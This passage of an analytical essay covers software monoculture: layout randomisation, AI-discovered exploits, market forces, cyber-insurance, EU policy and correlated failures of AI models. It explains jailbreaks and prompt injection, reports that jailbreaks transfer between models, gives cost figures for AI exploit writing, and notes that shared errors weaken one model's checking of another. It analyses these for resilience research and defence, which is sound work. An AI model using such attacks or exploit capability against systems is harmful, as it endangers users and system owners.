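The protection gained by randomising a program's layout depends on keeping that layout secret. Larsen and colleagues compare it to cryptography because an attack can succeed by chance, so there must be enough possible layouts to make that unlikely.

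Suppose an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a machine's layout. A botnet builder who attacks a million machines once each captures about 1,000 of them, so the defence protects 99.9 per cent. An attacker targeting one server can keep guessing. If the server restarts with the same layout after each crash, the attacker needs about 500 guesses on average. If it chooses a new layout each time, the average is 1,000. Randomisation therefore limits a mass attack much better than it stops a persistent attacker, unless someone notices the crashes.

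An attacker who learns a program's layout from a leak no longer has to guess it. The experts at the Air Force workshop warned that the record a program saves when it crashes might reveal its layout, so a failed attack could help the next one succeed. They also noted that this defence turns takeovers into crashes, a serious drawback for a military command system that has to keep working.

Structural protection, such as running two variants with no addresses in common, does not depend on secrecy, but it works only against the kinds of attack it was built to detect.

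Using different products does not require hiding which computer runs which product, because knowing this does not give the products the same flaws. But each product probably has its own undiscovered flaws. An attacker who has to defeat several products needs to find a flaw in each, and AI could make that much easier.

### What AI changed in 2026

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Choosing a different product therefore does not guarantee avoiding exploitable flaws. The search was also cheap compared with expert labour. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings, the most serious of which would let an attacker crash computers over a network.

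The model could also exploit flaws that vendors had just corrected. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave it security patches to study, and it wrote working exploits for 8 of 18 flaws in Firefox and 8 of 21 in Windows. The Windows exploits cost about $2,000 each on average.

These tests covered only part of a real attack. The Firefox exploits ran against one component of the browser, and the Windows exploits worked only for someone who could already run programs on the computer. An attacker would also have to find victims, reach their machines and avoid detection.

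Anthropic was testing its own model, but outside evaluations also found a large improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks and estimates that Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those benchmarks measure exploit writing. Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws, because companies had also greatly increased their spending on looking for them. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, reported significant progress on multi-step simulated attacks.

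### Whether cheap exploits make diversity less useful

If exploits become cheaper, so does attacking an additional system. In the botnet example, cutting the cost of an exploit from $20,000 to $2,000 raises the break-even point from 5 systems to 50, far more than the number of widely used operating systems. For an attacker who has to defeat both systems in an office, the second exploit adds only $2,000, while the office still has to pay people to look after two systems.

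Cheap exploits also weaken the calculation by Vogel and colleagues, in which a voting service remained safe even if a tenth of its rewritten functions contained new faults. They assumed that each server has 200 critical functions and that attackers can exploit 3.7 per cent of faults. On those figures, each server would have about 20 new faults and a 53 per cent chance that at least one was exploitable. If the faults were independent, there would be a 73 per cent chance that at least two of the four servers had an exploitable one. The safety of the service therefore seems to depend on attackers having to use the same exploit on two servers, which is a risky assumption when a second exploit costs so little.

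*Rising From the Ashes* (2026) argues that defenders could also use AI agents to make diversification practical, by having them generate variants and change a system's configuration before attackers adapt. Such changes often have to happen within seconds, which is too fast for people, and few people have the necessary expertise. This is a proposal, and the agents would still have to preserve the system's speed and compatibility.

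Compiler-made variants are already much cheaper than exploits. In 2013, Homescu and colleagues could build a variant of Firefox for about a cent, so even a $2 exploit for each variant would cost 200 times as much. But adapting an existing exploit to a new layout may be far cheaper than writing the first one. Automated diversification will remain a strong defence against mass attacks unless attackers can make that adaptation almost free.

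### Whether faster patching matters more

Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes. In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour, but Mozilla took a median of 19 days to release a new version of the browser after publishing a fix in its source code. Microsoft's service for updating fleets of Windows computers typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90 per cent of them, and forces them to restart only on day 11. Epoch AI concludes that if models like Mythos were widely available, patching would have to be much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks.

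To compare faster patching with adding a second operating system, suppose each system receives one important patch every 30 days, the two systems' patches arrive at unrelated times, and attackers have an exploit as soon as a patch appears.

| Time to install a patch | Days when a single system is exposed | Days when at least one of two is exposed | Days when both are exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 37% | 60% | 13% |
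| 2 days | 7% | 13% | 0.4% |

Faster patching helps against both the thief, who needs to compromise only one system, and the saboteur, who needs to compromise both. Adding a second system helps only against the saboteur and gives the thief more opportunities. An office that can do only one should therefore usually choose faster patching, especially if running a second system would take staff away from installing patches.

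Patching cannot help before a patch exists. In April 2026, vendors had not yet fixed more than 99 per cent of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues had found. Some industrial and medical equipment also goes a long time without updates because it has to keep running or depends on its manufacturer for new software. A hospital with two makes of such equipment could keep one working after an attack on the other, if they did not share the same flaw and the attacker did not have exploits for both.

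## Why markets favour uniform software

Many organisations run one operating system even when a second would keep part of them working during an attack. Buyers choose what others already use because it is more convenient and usually cheaper.

### What draws buyers to the same product

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. Suppose 90 people in an office use one word processor and 10 use another. A new employee who picks the first can easily exchange documents with nine times as many colleagues, and makes that program slightly more attractive to the next newcomer. Geer and colleagues cited Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of users, because the number of possible pairs of users grows at about that rate. The law surely exaggerates the value of a popular word processor, since nobody exchanges documents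 with every other user.

Switching costs keep existing customers with their current software. A company that changes its operating system has to retrain its staff, convert files and replace or rewrite programs. If a rival system would save $100 per employee each year but the change would cost $800 per employee, the company would need eight years to recover the money.

Uniformity also brings economies of scale in running computers. According to Schneider's report on the 2007 Air Force workshop, identical machines are easier to manage, people need less training when they move between departments, and the cost of any training is spread over more users.

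Finally, a company can sell several products as a bundle. Microsoft added Access, Outlook and Publisher to Office over the years. A customer who has already paid for a program as part of a bundle has little reason to buy a competitor's, even if it is better.

These forces are weaker where products work well together. *Software diversity* (Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, 2012) used market figures for 2011 in which Windows had 91 per cent of desktop computers, while three browsers had 56, 23 and 21 per cent of their market. All browsers display more or less the same web pages, so people can choose one without asking what their colleagues use, and switching takes minutes.

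### Who bears the risk of a joint failure

An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision has for people who had no part in it. Suppose each of 100 companies can choose a common system or a less common one, and the common one saves a company $10,000 a year. Each company that chooses the common system makes a joint failure slightly worse, which adds $150 a year to the expected losses of each of the 100 companies. Companies with other systems are also affected because they depend on the rest as suppliers and customers.

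| One company's choice | Its result if the other 99 choose the common system | Its result if the other 99 choose different systems |
|---|---|---|
| The common system | −$5,000 | +$9,850 |
| A different system | −$14,850 | $0 |

Suppose each of 100 companies is $9,850 better off with the common system, whatever the others choose. All 100 will then choose it, and each will end up $5,000 worse off than if none had.

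Uniformity is still efficient if each company that joins adds less than $100 to everyone's losses from joint failures. If the figure were $60 instead of $150, each of the 100 companies would gain $4,000 a year when all of them used the common system.

The example leaves out network effects. Each new user also makes the common system more useful to its other users, and a company that picks an unusual system inconveniences its partners. So the externality does not prove that there is too much uniformity, but it does mean that a product's popularity is poor evidence that the risk is worth taking.

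Identical copies of a program can even protect one another. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that the copies split the work of watching for attacks, with any copy that detects one warning the rest. If full monitoring doubled a program's running time, 100 copies could each do a hundredth of it and run about 1 per cent slower.

Even buyers who want diversity may fail to achieve it without coordination. Neti and colleagues modelled two computer owners who have the same vulnerable product and can each keep it or switch to the same alternative. If sharing a flaw costs each owner 10 and switching costs 4, the total cost is lowest when only one switches, but each would prefer the other to do it. If they can't agree, in the model's solution each keeps the product with a probability of (10 + 4) ÷ (2 × 10), or 70 per cent. They then end up with the same product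 58 per cent of the time, and their combined cost averages 14 instead of 4.

Neti and colleagues extended the model to many owners by assuming that the added risk always outweighs the added convenience as a product spreads. Windows' 91 per cent share suggests that buyers weighed the two differently or did not consider the risk.

### When a single company should diversify

Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, studied a company that divides its own computers between two products. In their model, an attack works on the first product, the second, or both, and each vulnerable computer then fails with probability π. For every attack that works on the first product, *m* attacks work on the second, and *c* work on both. If a company has *N* computers and runs the first product on a fraction *x* of them, the average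 number of failures per attack is

*N*π[(1 − *c*)*x* + (*m* − *c*)(1 − *x*) + *c*] ÷ (1 + *m* − *c*).

If the two products attract equally many attacks, *m* is 1 and *x* cancels out. Dividing the computers between the products then does not change the average number of failures, but the failures come in smaller groups. Chen and colleagues proved that losses vary less under diversity if the attack rates are comparable.

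Smaller groups reduce downtime because failed computers have to wait for repair. Suppose a company has 100 computers, an attack disables half of the vulnerable ones, and *c* is 0.1. One technician repairs one computer an hour. If all 100 computers are vulnerable, 50 fail, which causes 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 hours of downtime. If 50 are vulnerable, 25 fail, which causes 325 hours.

| Average per attack | All computers on one product | Half on each |
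|---|---|---|
| Chance of any failures | 53% | 100% |
| Computers that fail | 26 | 26 |
| Hours of downtime | 671 | 375 |

This is why *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, an economic analysis with a similar model, concludes that diversity can be worthwhile even for a company that doesn't mind taking risks. Diversity here reduces the average loss as well as the risk, whereas spreading money over several shares reduces only the risk. But the 296 hours saved per attack must be worth at least as much as the cost of maintaining a second product, and the saving disappears if the company can repair everything at once. With 50 technicians, the average downtime would be 26 hours with one product or two.

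The result also depends on how often the second product is attacked. If it attracted only a quarter as many attacks as the first, moving every computer to it would cut the downtime to 277 hours, compared with 408 for an even split. This advantage would last only while few other companies switched, since attackers tend to follow market share. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) finds that diversity does not always improve security, and that the quality of the alternatives matters.

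### Why shared failures make insurance expensive

Insurance could in principle make companies pay for the risks they take. *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) describes the hope that insurers would charge less to companies with better security and so make the whole internet safer. Correlated losses are a serious obstacle to this.

Suppose an insurer has 100 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $1 million. It will pay an average of $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, $4 million is enough to pay every claim in more than 99.5 per cent of years. If all the customers always lose at the same time, the insurer needs $100 million for the same level of safety.

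Premiums of $10,000 per customer supply the first $1 million. If investors charge 10 per cent a year to keep the rest available, each customer has to pay another $3,000 in the first case and $99,000 in the second. Few companies would pay a total of $109,000 a year to insure against a 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million.

Böhme and Kataria (2006), in *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance*, distinguished correlation between computer failures within a company, which makes the company want insurance, from correlation across companies, which makes the insurance expensive. A dishonest employee might sabotage every computer in one company and none elsewhere, so insurers can cover that risk fairly cheaply. A worm that attacks common software produces both kinds of correlation, so insurers have the most reason to avoid a risk that companies most want to insure against.

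Even affordable insurance would not remove the externality. Zhao, Xue and Whinston (2013), in *Managing Interdependent Information Security Risks*, found that insurance does not correct the poor investment decisions companies make when their security affects one another. They also examined having many companies hire the same security contractor, because it would take account of the harm its customers might do to each other. But those customers would then all depend on one contractor, as many companies depended on CrowdStrike in 2024.

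### One platform with automatic variation

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, argued that an organisation can keep a uniform system and still defend it well. The argument depends on how attackers react, and on three classes of attack that the pair had distinguished in their report on the Air Force workshop:

| Attack | What it exploits | One uniform system | Several products |
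|---|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Mistakes in setting up a machine | Safer, because experts can prepare one setup carefully | Riskier, because there are more setups to get right |
| Technology | Flaws in the software | Riskier, because every machine has the same flaws | Safer, if the flaws differ |
| Trust | Machines' trust in one another | No remedy | Riskier, because attackers can enter through any weak machine |

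Attackers tend to use the easiest method that works, so Birman and Schneider expected them to turn to software flaws once a uniform setup had removed most configuration mistakes. Automated diversification would make those flaws harder to exploit. The organisation would still save on administration and training, though somebody would have to debug programs that differ from machine to machine.

This plan makes sense against attackers if configuration mistakes are the main problem, but the workshop's experts had only guessed that they were. Their report also warned that a government's hackers are unlikely to use subtle attacks while obvious ones work, so past attacks are a poor guide to future ones. The plan does little about accidents either, because every variant comes from the same supplier and can receive the same faulty update.

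### Limiting any system to half the machines

Geer and colleagues thought that limiting any operating system to 50 per cent of the machines in a government or critical industry would "moot monoculture risk". The limit would make a total failure less likely, but one flaw could still stop half the machines.

The limit would also be expensive. The US Department of Homeland Security would have had to replace Windows on about 100,000 of its desktops. At $1,000 each, that comes to $100 million, not including the cost of supporting the second system.

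Bradner (2004) doubted there were enough products for diversity to help much. He wrote that it would be "next to impossible" to find more than three operating systems for personal computers, and he called the warnings about monoculture, including some of his own, "accurate but irrelevant".

An industry-wide limit on the share of organisations using the same operating system need not make each organisation run two. Half of a country's hospitals could use one system and half another, so each hospital would keep most of its economies of scale. Somebody would still have to decide which hospitals switch and who pays. A rule about operating systems would also not cover components that different systems share, such as OpenSSL.

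### Interoperability and liability

Forced interoperability addresses the reasons customers can't leave. One proposal in the 2003 report was to forbid Microsoft to release Office for Windows until it had equally good versions for Linux and the Mac. This could have delayed every release until the slowest version was ready. The alternative was to make Microsoft document the protocols of products such as Exchange, its email server, so that competitors could write compatible software. That seems the better proposal, although customers may stay with Microsoft even when they can switch.

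Geer and colleagues also warned that companies could use security as an excuse for lock-in. Microsoft was planning "trusted computing", which uses cryptography to check what software a machine is running. They feared an email program that would not communicate with any server but Microsoft's, supposedly to protect users from viruses.

They also wanted users to be able to sue when security flaws harmed them, and argued that a company that locks in its customers should be responsible if the whole monoculture fails. Liability would make software companies consider losses that buyers ignore, and the amount they might owe would grow with market share. However, small companies and volunteer programmers are least able to pay large claims, so badly designed rules could drive out the alternatives needed for diversity.

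### What governments have done

The United States did little about the 2003 proposals. European governments have recently been more active, mainly because they worry that the US government could order an American supplier to cut them off or hand over their data. In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 mailboxes from Microsoft's email software to open-source products. Denmark's digital ministry announced in June 2025 that it would replace Microsoft Office with the free LibreOffice. In January 2026 France said its ministries would by 2027 replace Teams, Zoom and similar services with Visio, a state-built video-meeting service.

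These decisions make the world's software slightly more diverse, because a flaw in Teams would no longer interrupt French ministries along with other Teams users. But they can make the software within one government more uniform. French ministries, for example, would go from several video services to one if they used only Visio.

The European Union has also acted on bundling and lock-in. In September 2025 Microsoft made binding commitments to the European Commission to sell versions of Office without Teams at a lower price and to let competing services work better with its products. The Data Act, which began to apply the same month, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a competitor, and from January 2027 it bans charges for switching. Neither measure limits any company's market share.

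New EU liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026. Individuals will be able to claim for injuries, damaged property and lost private data, but companies will not be able to claim for lost business. Similar rules would not have compensated Delta for the flights it cancelled during the CrowdStrike outage. When many systems fail together, much of the cost will therefore still fall on people who did not choose the software.

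### Whether AI makes a second implementation affordable

Bradner's objection that there are too few products might weaken if AI can write new ones cheaply. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the best-known test. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a browser, and works for Anthropic, which owns it. Using up to about 64 copies of Claude at once, he translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into another language, Rust, in 11 days.

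The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites by hand often take longer than planned because the original keeps gaining features that the new version has to copy. An 11-day rewrite largely avoids this problem.

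The speed of the rewrite depended on Bun's roughly 60,000 existing tests, which made more than a million checks and worked with either version. A project without such tests would have to write them first or let its customers find the mistakes. Even with the tests, the rewrite introduced 19 known faults, mostly where code looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. The team then carried out 11 rounds of security review and ran 100 billion tests on the parts that read files and code, which led to about 15 corrections.

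The two versions were also more alike than the change of language suggests. Claude translated the program file by file and kept its structure, and both versions used the same outside libraries for encryption, databases and running JavaScript. At least one old mistake survived the translation. In Zig, it could have made Bun write past the end of a block of memory on some systems, but in Rust it made the program crash. The versions probably differ most in their memory errors, which attackers often exploit, because Rust prevents many of them.

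Bun's developers replaced the Zig version with the Rust version instead of keeping both. Willison (2026) found the Rust version running inside Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, apparently on millions of devices, so Claude Code's users had moved from one common version to another.

To gain any diversity, a company would have to maintain both versions. It would have to add every feature and security patch twice, and its support staff would need to know which version each customer had. If this took two engineers at $200,000 a year each, five years of maintenance would cost $2 million, about twelve times as much as the rewrite. AI could reduce that cost by translating each change, but people would still have to investigate whenever the versions behaved differently and decide which was right.

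Cheap rewriting could still weaken lock-in. Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed when Claude Code began using the new version, so the switch took its users almost no effort. A competitor that copied a dominant product's behaviour just as closely could spare customers most of the retraining and file conversion. It would need detailed knowledge of the product's interfaces and a thorough set of tests, which the owner may keep private. Because writing the code is now cheaper, publishing interfaces, as demanded in 2003, could help competition more than it would have then.

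## Dependence on a few AI models

The forces that concentrated the market for operating systems also act on AI models. Few companies can afford to train a leading model, and customers tend to buy the best one or the one they already know. Critics claim that many organisations now rely on the same few models, or on models so alike that one event or mistake can harm many of them at once. This is really four claims, and each needs its own evidence:

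- An outage, or a supplier's decision to withdraw access, can stop work at many organisations together.
- One attack can work on every product built on a model, and perhaps on other models too.
- Models can make the same errors of judgement, so that many organisations reach the same wrong decision.
- A model can write the same mistakes into programs for different companies.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that three providers received 88 per cent of business spending on language models: Anthropic 40 per cent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. This often-quoted estimate drew on a survey of about 500 American decision-makers. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it had a stake in how the providers ranked, though less of a stake in their combined share.

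Spending is also an imperfect measure of dependence. A company that runs a free model on its own computers pays the model's maker nothing, so spending can make the market look more concentrated than it is. Spending can hide concentration too, because applications from different sellers may run on the same model or cloud service, as Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out.

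### Outages and lost access

On 10 June 2025, ChatGPT was partly unavailable for much of the day. OpenAI traced the failure to a routine operating system update that cut many of its processors off from the network. Customers with nothing else in common lost the same service, although their own computers kept working.

Users can get around an outage at one AI company by switching to another company's model, but not if the outage comes from a supplier that both companies rely on. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, made both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unreachable for many users. The two companies had trained their models separately, but both used Cloudflare to deliver their web pages.

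A supplier or a government can also cut off access deliberately. In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude. Windsurf, which makes coding tools, had less than five days' notice, according to its chief executive. In February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses, and a federal judge blocked the order the following month. These decisions affected one company and one government, but a supplier could withdraw a model from all its customers just as quickly.

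None of these incidents did as much damage as the CrowdStrike failure, probably because most people could wait a few hours for a chatbot. An outage could do more damage when AI agents carry out transactions without asking anyone. Insurers have begun to plan for such outages. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that lists an outage at a critical AI provider as one of four AI loss scenarios. According to the report, such losses may not fit neatly into one type of insurance.

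### Attacks that work on several models

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in something the model reads, such as an email, that the model follows as if it came from its user.

Products built on the same model normally share its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one product and try it on the others, much as attackers study their own copy of a program before attacking other people's. The attack may still fail on a product with stricter filters or fewer permissions.

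Attacks transfer less reliably between different models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues generated jailbreaks on small public models and tried them on commercial ones. The jailbreaks worked on most requests to GPT-3.5 but on only about 2 per cent of requests to Claude 2. Other researchers later had little success transferring jailbreaks hidden in images. But in a public contest in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 AI agents to break their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and the organisers found that successful attacks on one agent often worked on others.

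A second model may resist an attack that worked on the first, but a company cannot assume that it will. A jailbreak is also less predictable than a buffer overflow. Because a model's answers vary, a jailbreak may work only some of the time even on one model, but an attacker can usually try again.

### How often models make the same mistake

The best measurements of shared errors come from multiple-choice tests. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the published answers of more than 400 model entries on two leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

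| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models agreed more often. On HELM, the researchers' equation gives an agreement rate of 60 per cent for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only about 2 percentage points.

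Some models with different names were practically the same. A Google model and one from the company Writer both got the same roughly 3,100 HELM questions wrong, about 22 per cent of the total, and their answers differed on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Buying both would have given a customer almost no diversity.

Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure corrects for the fact that two good models agree often simply because both are right:

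similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right on 81 per cent and would give the same wrong answer on another 0.3 per cent. If they agree on 91 per cent, their similarity is about 0.52, where 0 means no more agreement than independent models would show and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

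### How much of the agreement is real

Random choice is a low baseline. Test writers try to make some wrong answers tempting, so people would also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. They also cite Wenger and Kenett, who did compare models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' responses resembled one another much more than the people's did.

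Mistakes in the answer key can also look like shared errors, and can make better models appear to err more alike even when their real errors are unrelated. Suppose a test has 100 four-option questions and the key is wrong on 4. Two excellent models answer those 4 correctly and are marked wrong. If they also both fail on 6 other questions, and choose the same wrong answer on 2 of them by chance, they agree on 6 of their 10 apparent errors, or 60 per cent. Two weak models that also answer the 4 correctly, but both fail on 60 other questions and choose the same wrong answer on 20 by chance, agree on only 24 of 64, or 38 per cent.

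This is a practical concern, because Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6 per cent of the questions in MMLU, the test behind the HELM figures, contain errors. Such errors cannot explain all of the agreement between models. Many of the Hugging Face models were weak and failed on far more questions than there are errors in any answer key, yet pairs still agreed more than three times as often as expected by chance.

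A similar problem affects a third measurement by Kim and colleagues, in which 20 models rated how well people's résumés matched job descriptions. The researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating and found that the differences were strongly correlated between models. But any error in the human rating affects every model's difference. If the human rater's errors vary as much as each model's, this alone produces a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation rises as the models improve.

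*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives more extreme cases. All 37 models it tested got 160 questions wrong. If they had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers, about 23 per cent of the models would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Such questions are worth checking for shared misconceptions and for mistakes in the answer key.

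### Using one model to check another

Shared errors matter most when a company relies on a second model to catch the first one's mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong on 10 per cent of questions and both are wrong on 6 per cent. If they give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer to 3.6 per cent of all questions, and comparing their answers doesn't reveal the mistake. If their errors were independent and each question had four options, that figure would be about 0.3 per cent. The second model still exposes nearly two-thirds of the first one's mistakes, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to expose 97 per cent.

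Kim and colleagues found the same weakness when one model graded others. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. It underrated more accurate models. Developers who use AI graders therefore need people to check some answers, or errors shared by the grader and the model it grades will be counted as correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found a similar pattern in law. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. On 98.4 per cent of questions, at least one model was right, so some model had the right answer in about nine out of ten cases where the vote was wrong. A lawyer who investigated every disagreement among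 the models could have caught most of the vote's mistakes, but would also have had to investigate many answers that were right.

### Why a better algorithm can leave every employer worse off

A shared model can do harm even without an outage, an attack or an unusual mistake. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own staff or an algorithm that both firms can buy. The two firms' staff make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

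The theorem has two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top choice on either list is better on average than its second choice. The other is that the firm hiring second does better on average if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however accurate the firms' staff are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should buy whatever the other does, even though the two firms together would hire better people if both used their own staff.

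A small invented example shows how this can happen. One of three candidates is worth $100,000 more to an employer than either of the others, who are equally good. Each firm's staff overlook her 20 per cent of the time and rank her last. The algorithm does so only 10 per cent of the time. This table gives a firm's average gain from the chance of hiring her:

| The firm's choice | If the other firm uses its own staff | If the other firm uses the algorithm |
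|---|---|---|
| Own staff | $48,000 | $44,000 |
| Algorithm | $54,000 | $45,000 |

The algorithm is the better choice in both columns, so both firms buy it and gain $45,000 each. Each would have gained $48,000 if both had used their own staff, because two independent teams both overlook her only 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), whereas two firms using the same algorithm both overlook her 10 per cent of the time. The best arrangement would be for one firm to use the algorithm and the other its staff, since both would then overlook her only 2 per cent of the time.

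The loss can be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. In another it falls by about 4 per cent. The effect also depends on what kind of errors the rankings contain. Under one standard model of ranking errors, it makes no difference whether the rankings are independent. Under another, a firm can sometimes do better by using its competitor's ranking than an equally accurate one of its own. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the staff, every firm should use it.

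Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) study a more general version of the model in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. They show that when each firm chooses its own best source of advice, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best possible total. They call this reassuring, and it is compared with unlimited harm, but losing up to half the value would still be serious.

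The limit also assumes that no candidate has negative value and that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. An algorithm that systematically undervalues good applicants from some background breaks the second assumption. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the limit weakens as such bias grows and disappears when the bias is large enough. The limit therefore offers the least reassurance about shared bias, which is a large part of what worries people about employers using the same hiring algorithm.

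### Hiring with different models

Kim and colleagues tested some of these predictions in simulations with real résumés and job descriptions. In one, every employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers had chosen at random, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview (0.75 to the power of 20). With 20 different language models, about 20 per cent got none. If all the employers had used one model, they would have interviewed the same people and left out 75 per cent.

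Many more people therefore got a chance when the models were different, even though the models' errors were correlated. Random choice is not the ideal either, since some applicants may be unsuitable for the job.

The results for employers were less favourable to diversity. In a simulated labour market where each firm hired one person, firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, better when they used several models picked at random, and best when they used the latest model from each of five companies. The latest models' errors were more alike than those of the randomly picked models, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

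Applicants who found work were, on average, happiest with their employer when all the firms used the same model. The most highly ranked people got offers from many firms and could choose among them. Applying to more firms helped less with a single model than with random hiring. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with about seven times as likely under random hiring. A common model thus hurts some applicants and helps others, whether or not its judgements are fair.

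### Habits in generated code

Programs from different companies can share a flaw without sharing any code if the same model wrote them. This will happen often only if the model makes similar choices each time. Kim and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues, who found in 2024 that code written by one model varies less than the code that model learned from. Changing the instructions or the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words did not restore the variety.

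The narrowing also occurs outside code. *The Flattening* (Hatmi, 2026) cites an experiment in which nine people who used ChatGPT to invent a toy all named it "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Of the ideas produced with AI, 94 per cent shared the same basic elements, while people working without it all produced different concepts.

Programmers often download packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public collections. AI models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist, and an attacker who predicts an invented name can publish a malicious package under it for programmers to download. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 pieces of code with 16 models and found that about a fifth of the recommended packages were invented. When they repeated a sample of the requests ten times, 43 per cent of the invented names came up every time, which makes them predictable. But most of the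 invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

In this case, different models have mostly different weaknesses, so using several would limit how many programmers fall for any one malicious package. The evidence that using several models helps is weaker for ordinary programming mistakes, because programs written by different models often fail on the same inputs. Evidence that a model repeats a habit also falls far short of showing that attackers can exploit a resulting flaw in thousands of products, which neither Wu's study nor Spracklen's measured.

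### The Zurich and St. Gallen study

In November 2026 Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, which treats these problems as a danger to whole industries. The university's announcement, *AI Resilience* (2026), warns that AI systems that seem independent can share weaknesses, which lets failures spread across many businesses.

*Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) distinguishes concentration from correlation. Concentration arises when organisations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so that one disruption affects them all. Correlation arises when separate systems have similar data, design or decision rules and so fail in similar ways. Correlation is harder to see because nothing stops working. The first sign may be a pattern of complaints, insurance claims or lawsuits at companies that share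 no supplier.

The study sorts risks into four zones, according to how well people understand them and how far losses could spread:

| Zone | Kind of risk |
|---|---|
| 1 | Limited, understandable losses that existing insurance can in principle cover |
| 2 | Identifiable causes that can affect many companies at once |
| 3 | Errors that are hard to understand, with unclear liability or decision-making |
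| 4 | Systemic losses whose size and causes hardly anyone can determine in advance |

An outage at a large provider would fit the second zone. A bias shared by several models might begin in the third zone and could move to the fourth if enough companies automated the same decision.

The researchers advise companies to trace their dependence on AI beyond their direct suppliers, limit what AI systems may do, and test whether people can override the systems or keep operating without them. These precautions are sensible whether or not correlation turns out to be common.

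The study is weak evidence of how common the problem is. The university's researchers interviewed 50 people between July and September 2026, and 36 of them were executives at Zurich, which sells insurance against such losses. Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) notes that the zones are only conceptual and have no failure probabilities. According to Business Quarter, the study did not measure how often systemic failures happen or what they cost. Its main example, the CrowdStrike failure, did not directly involve AI.

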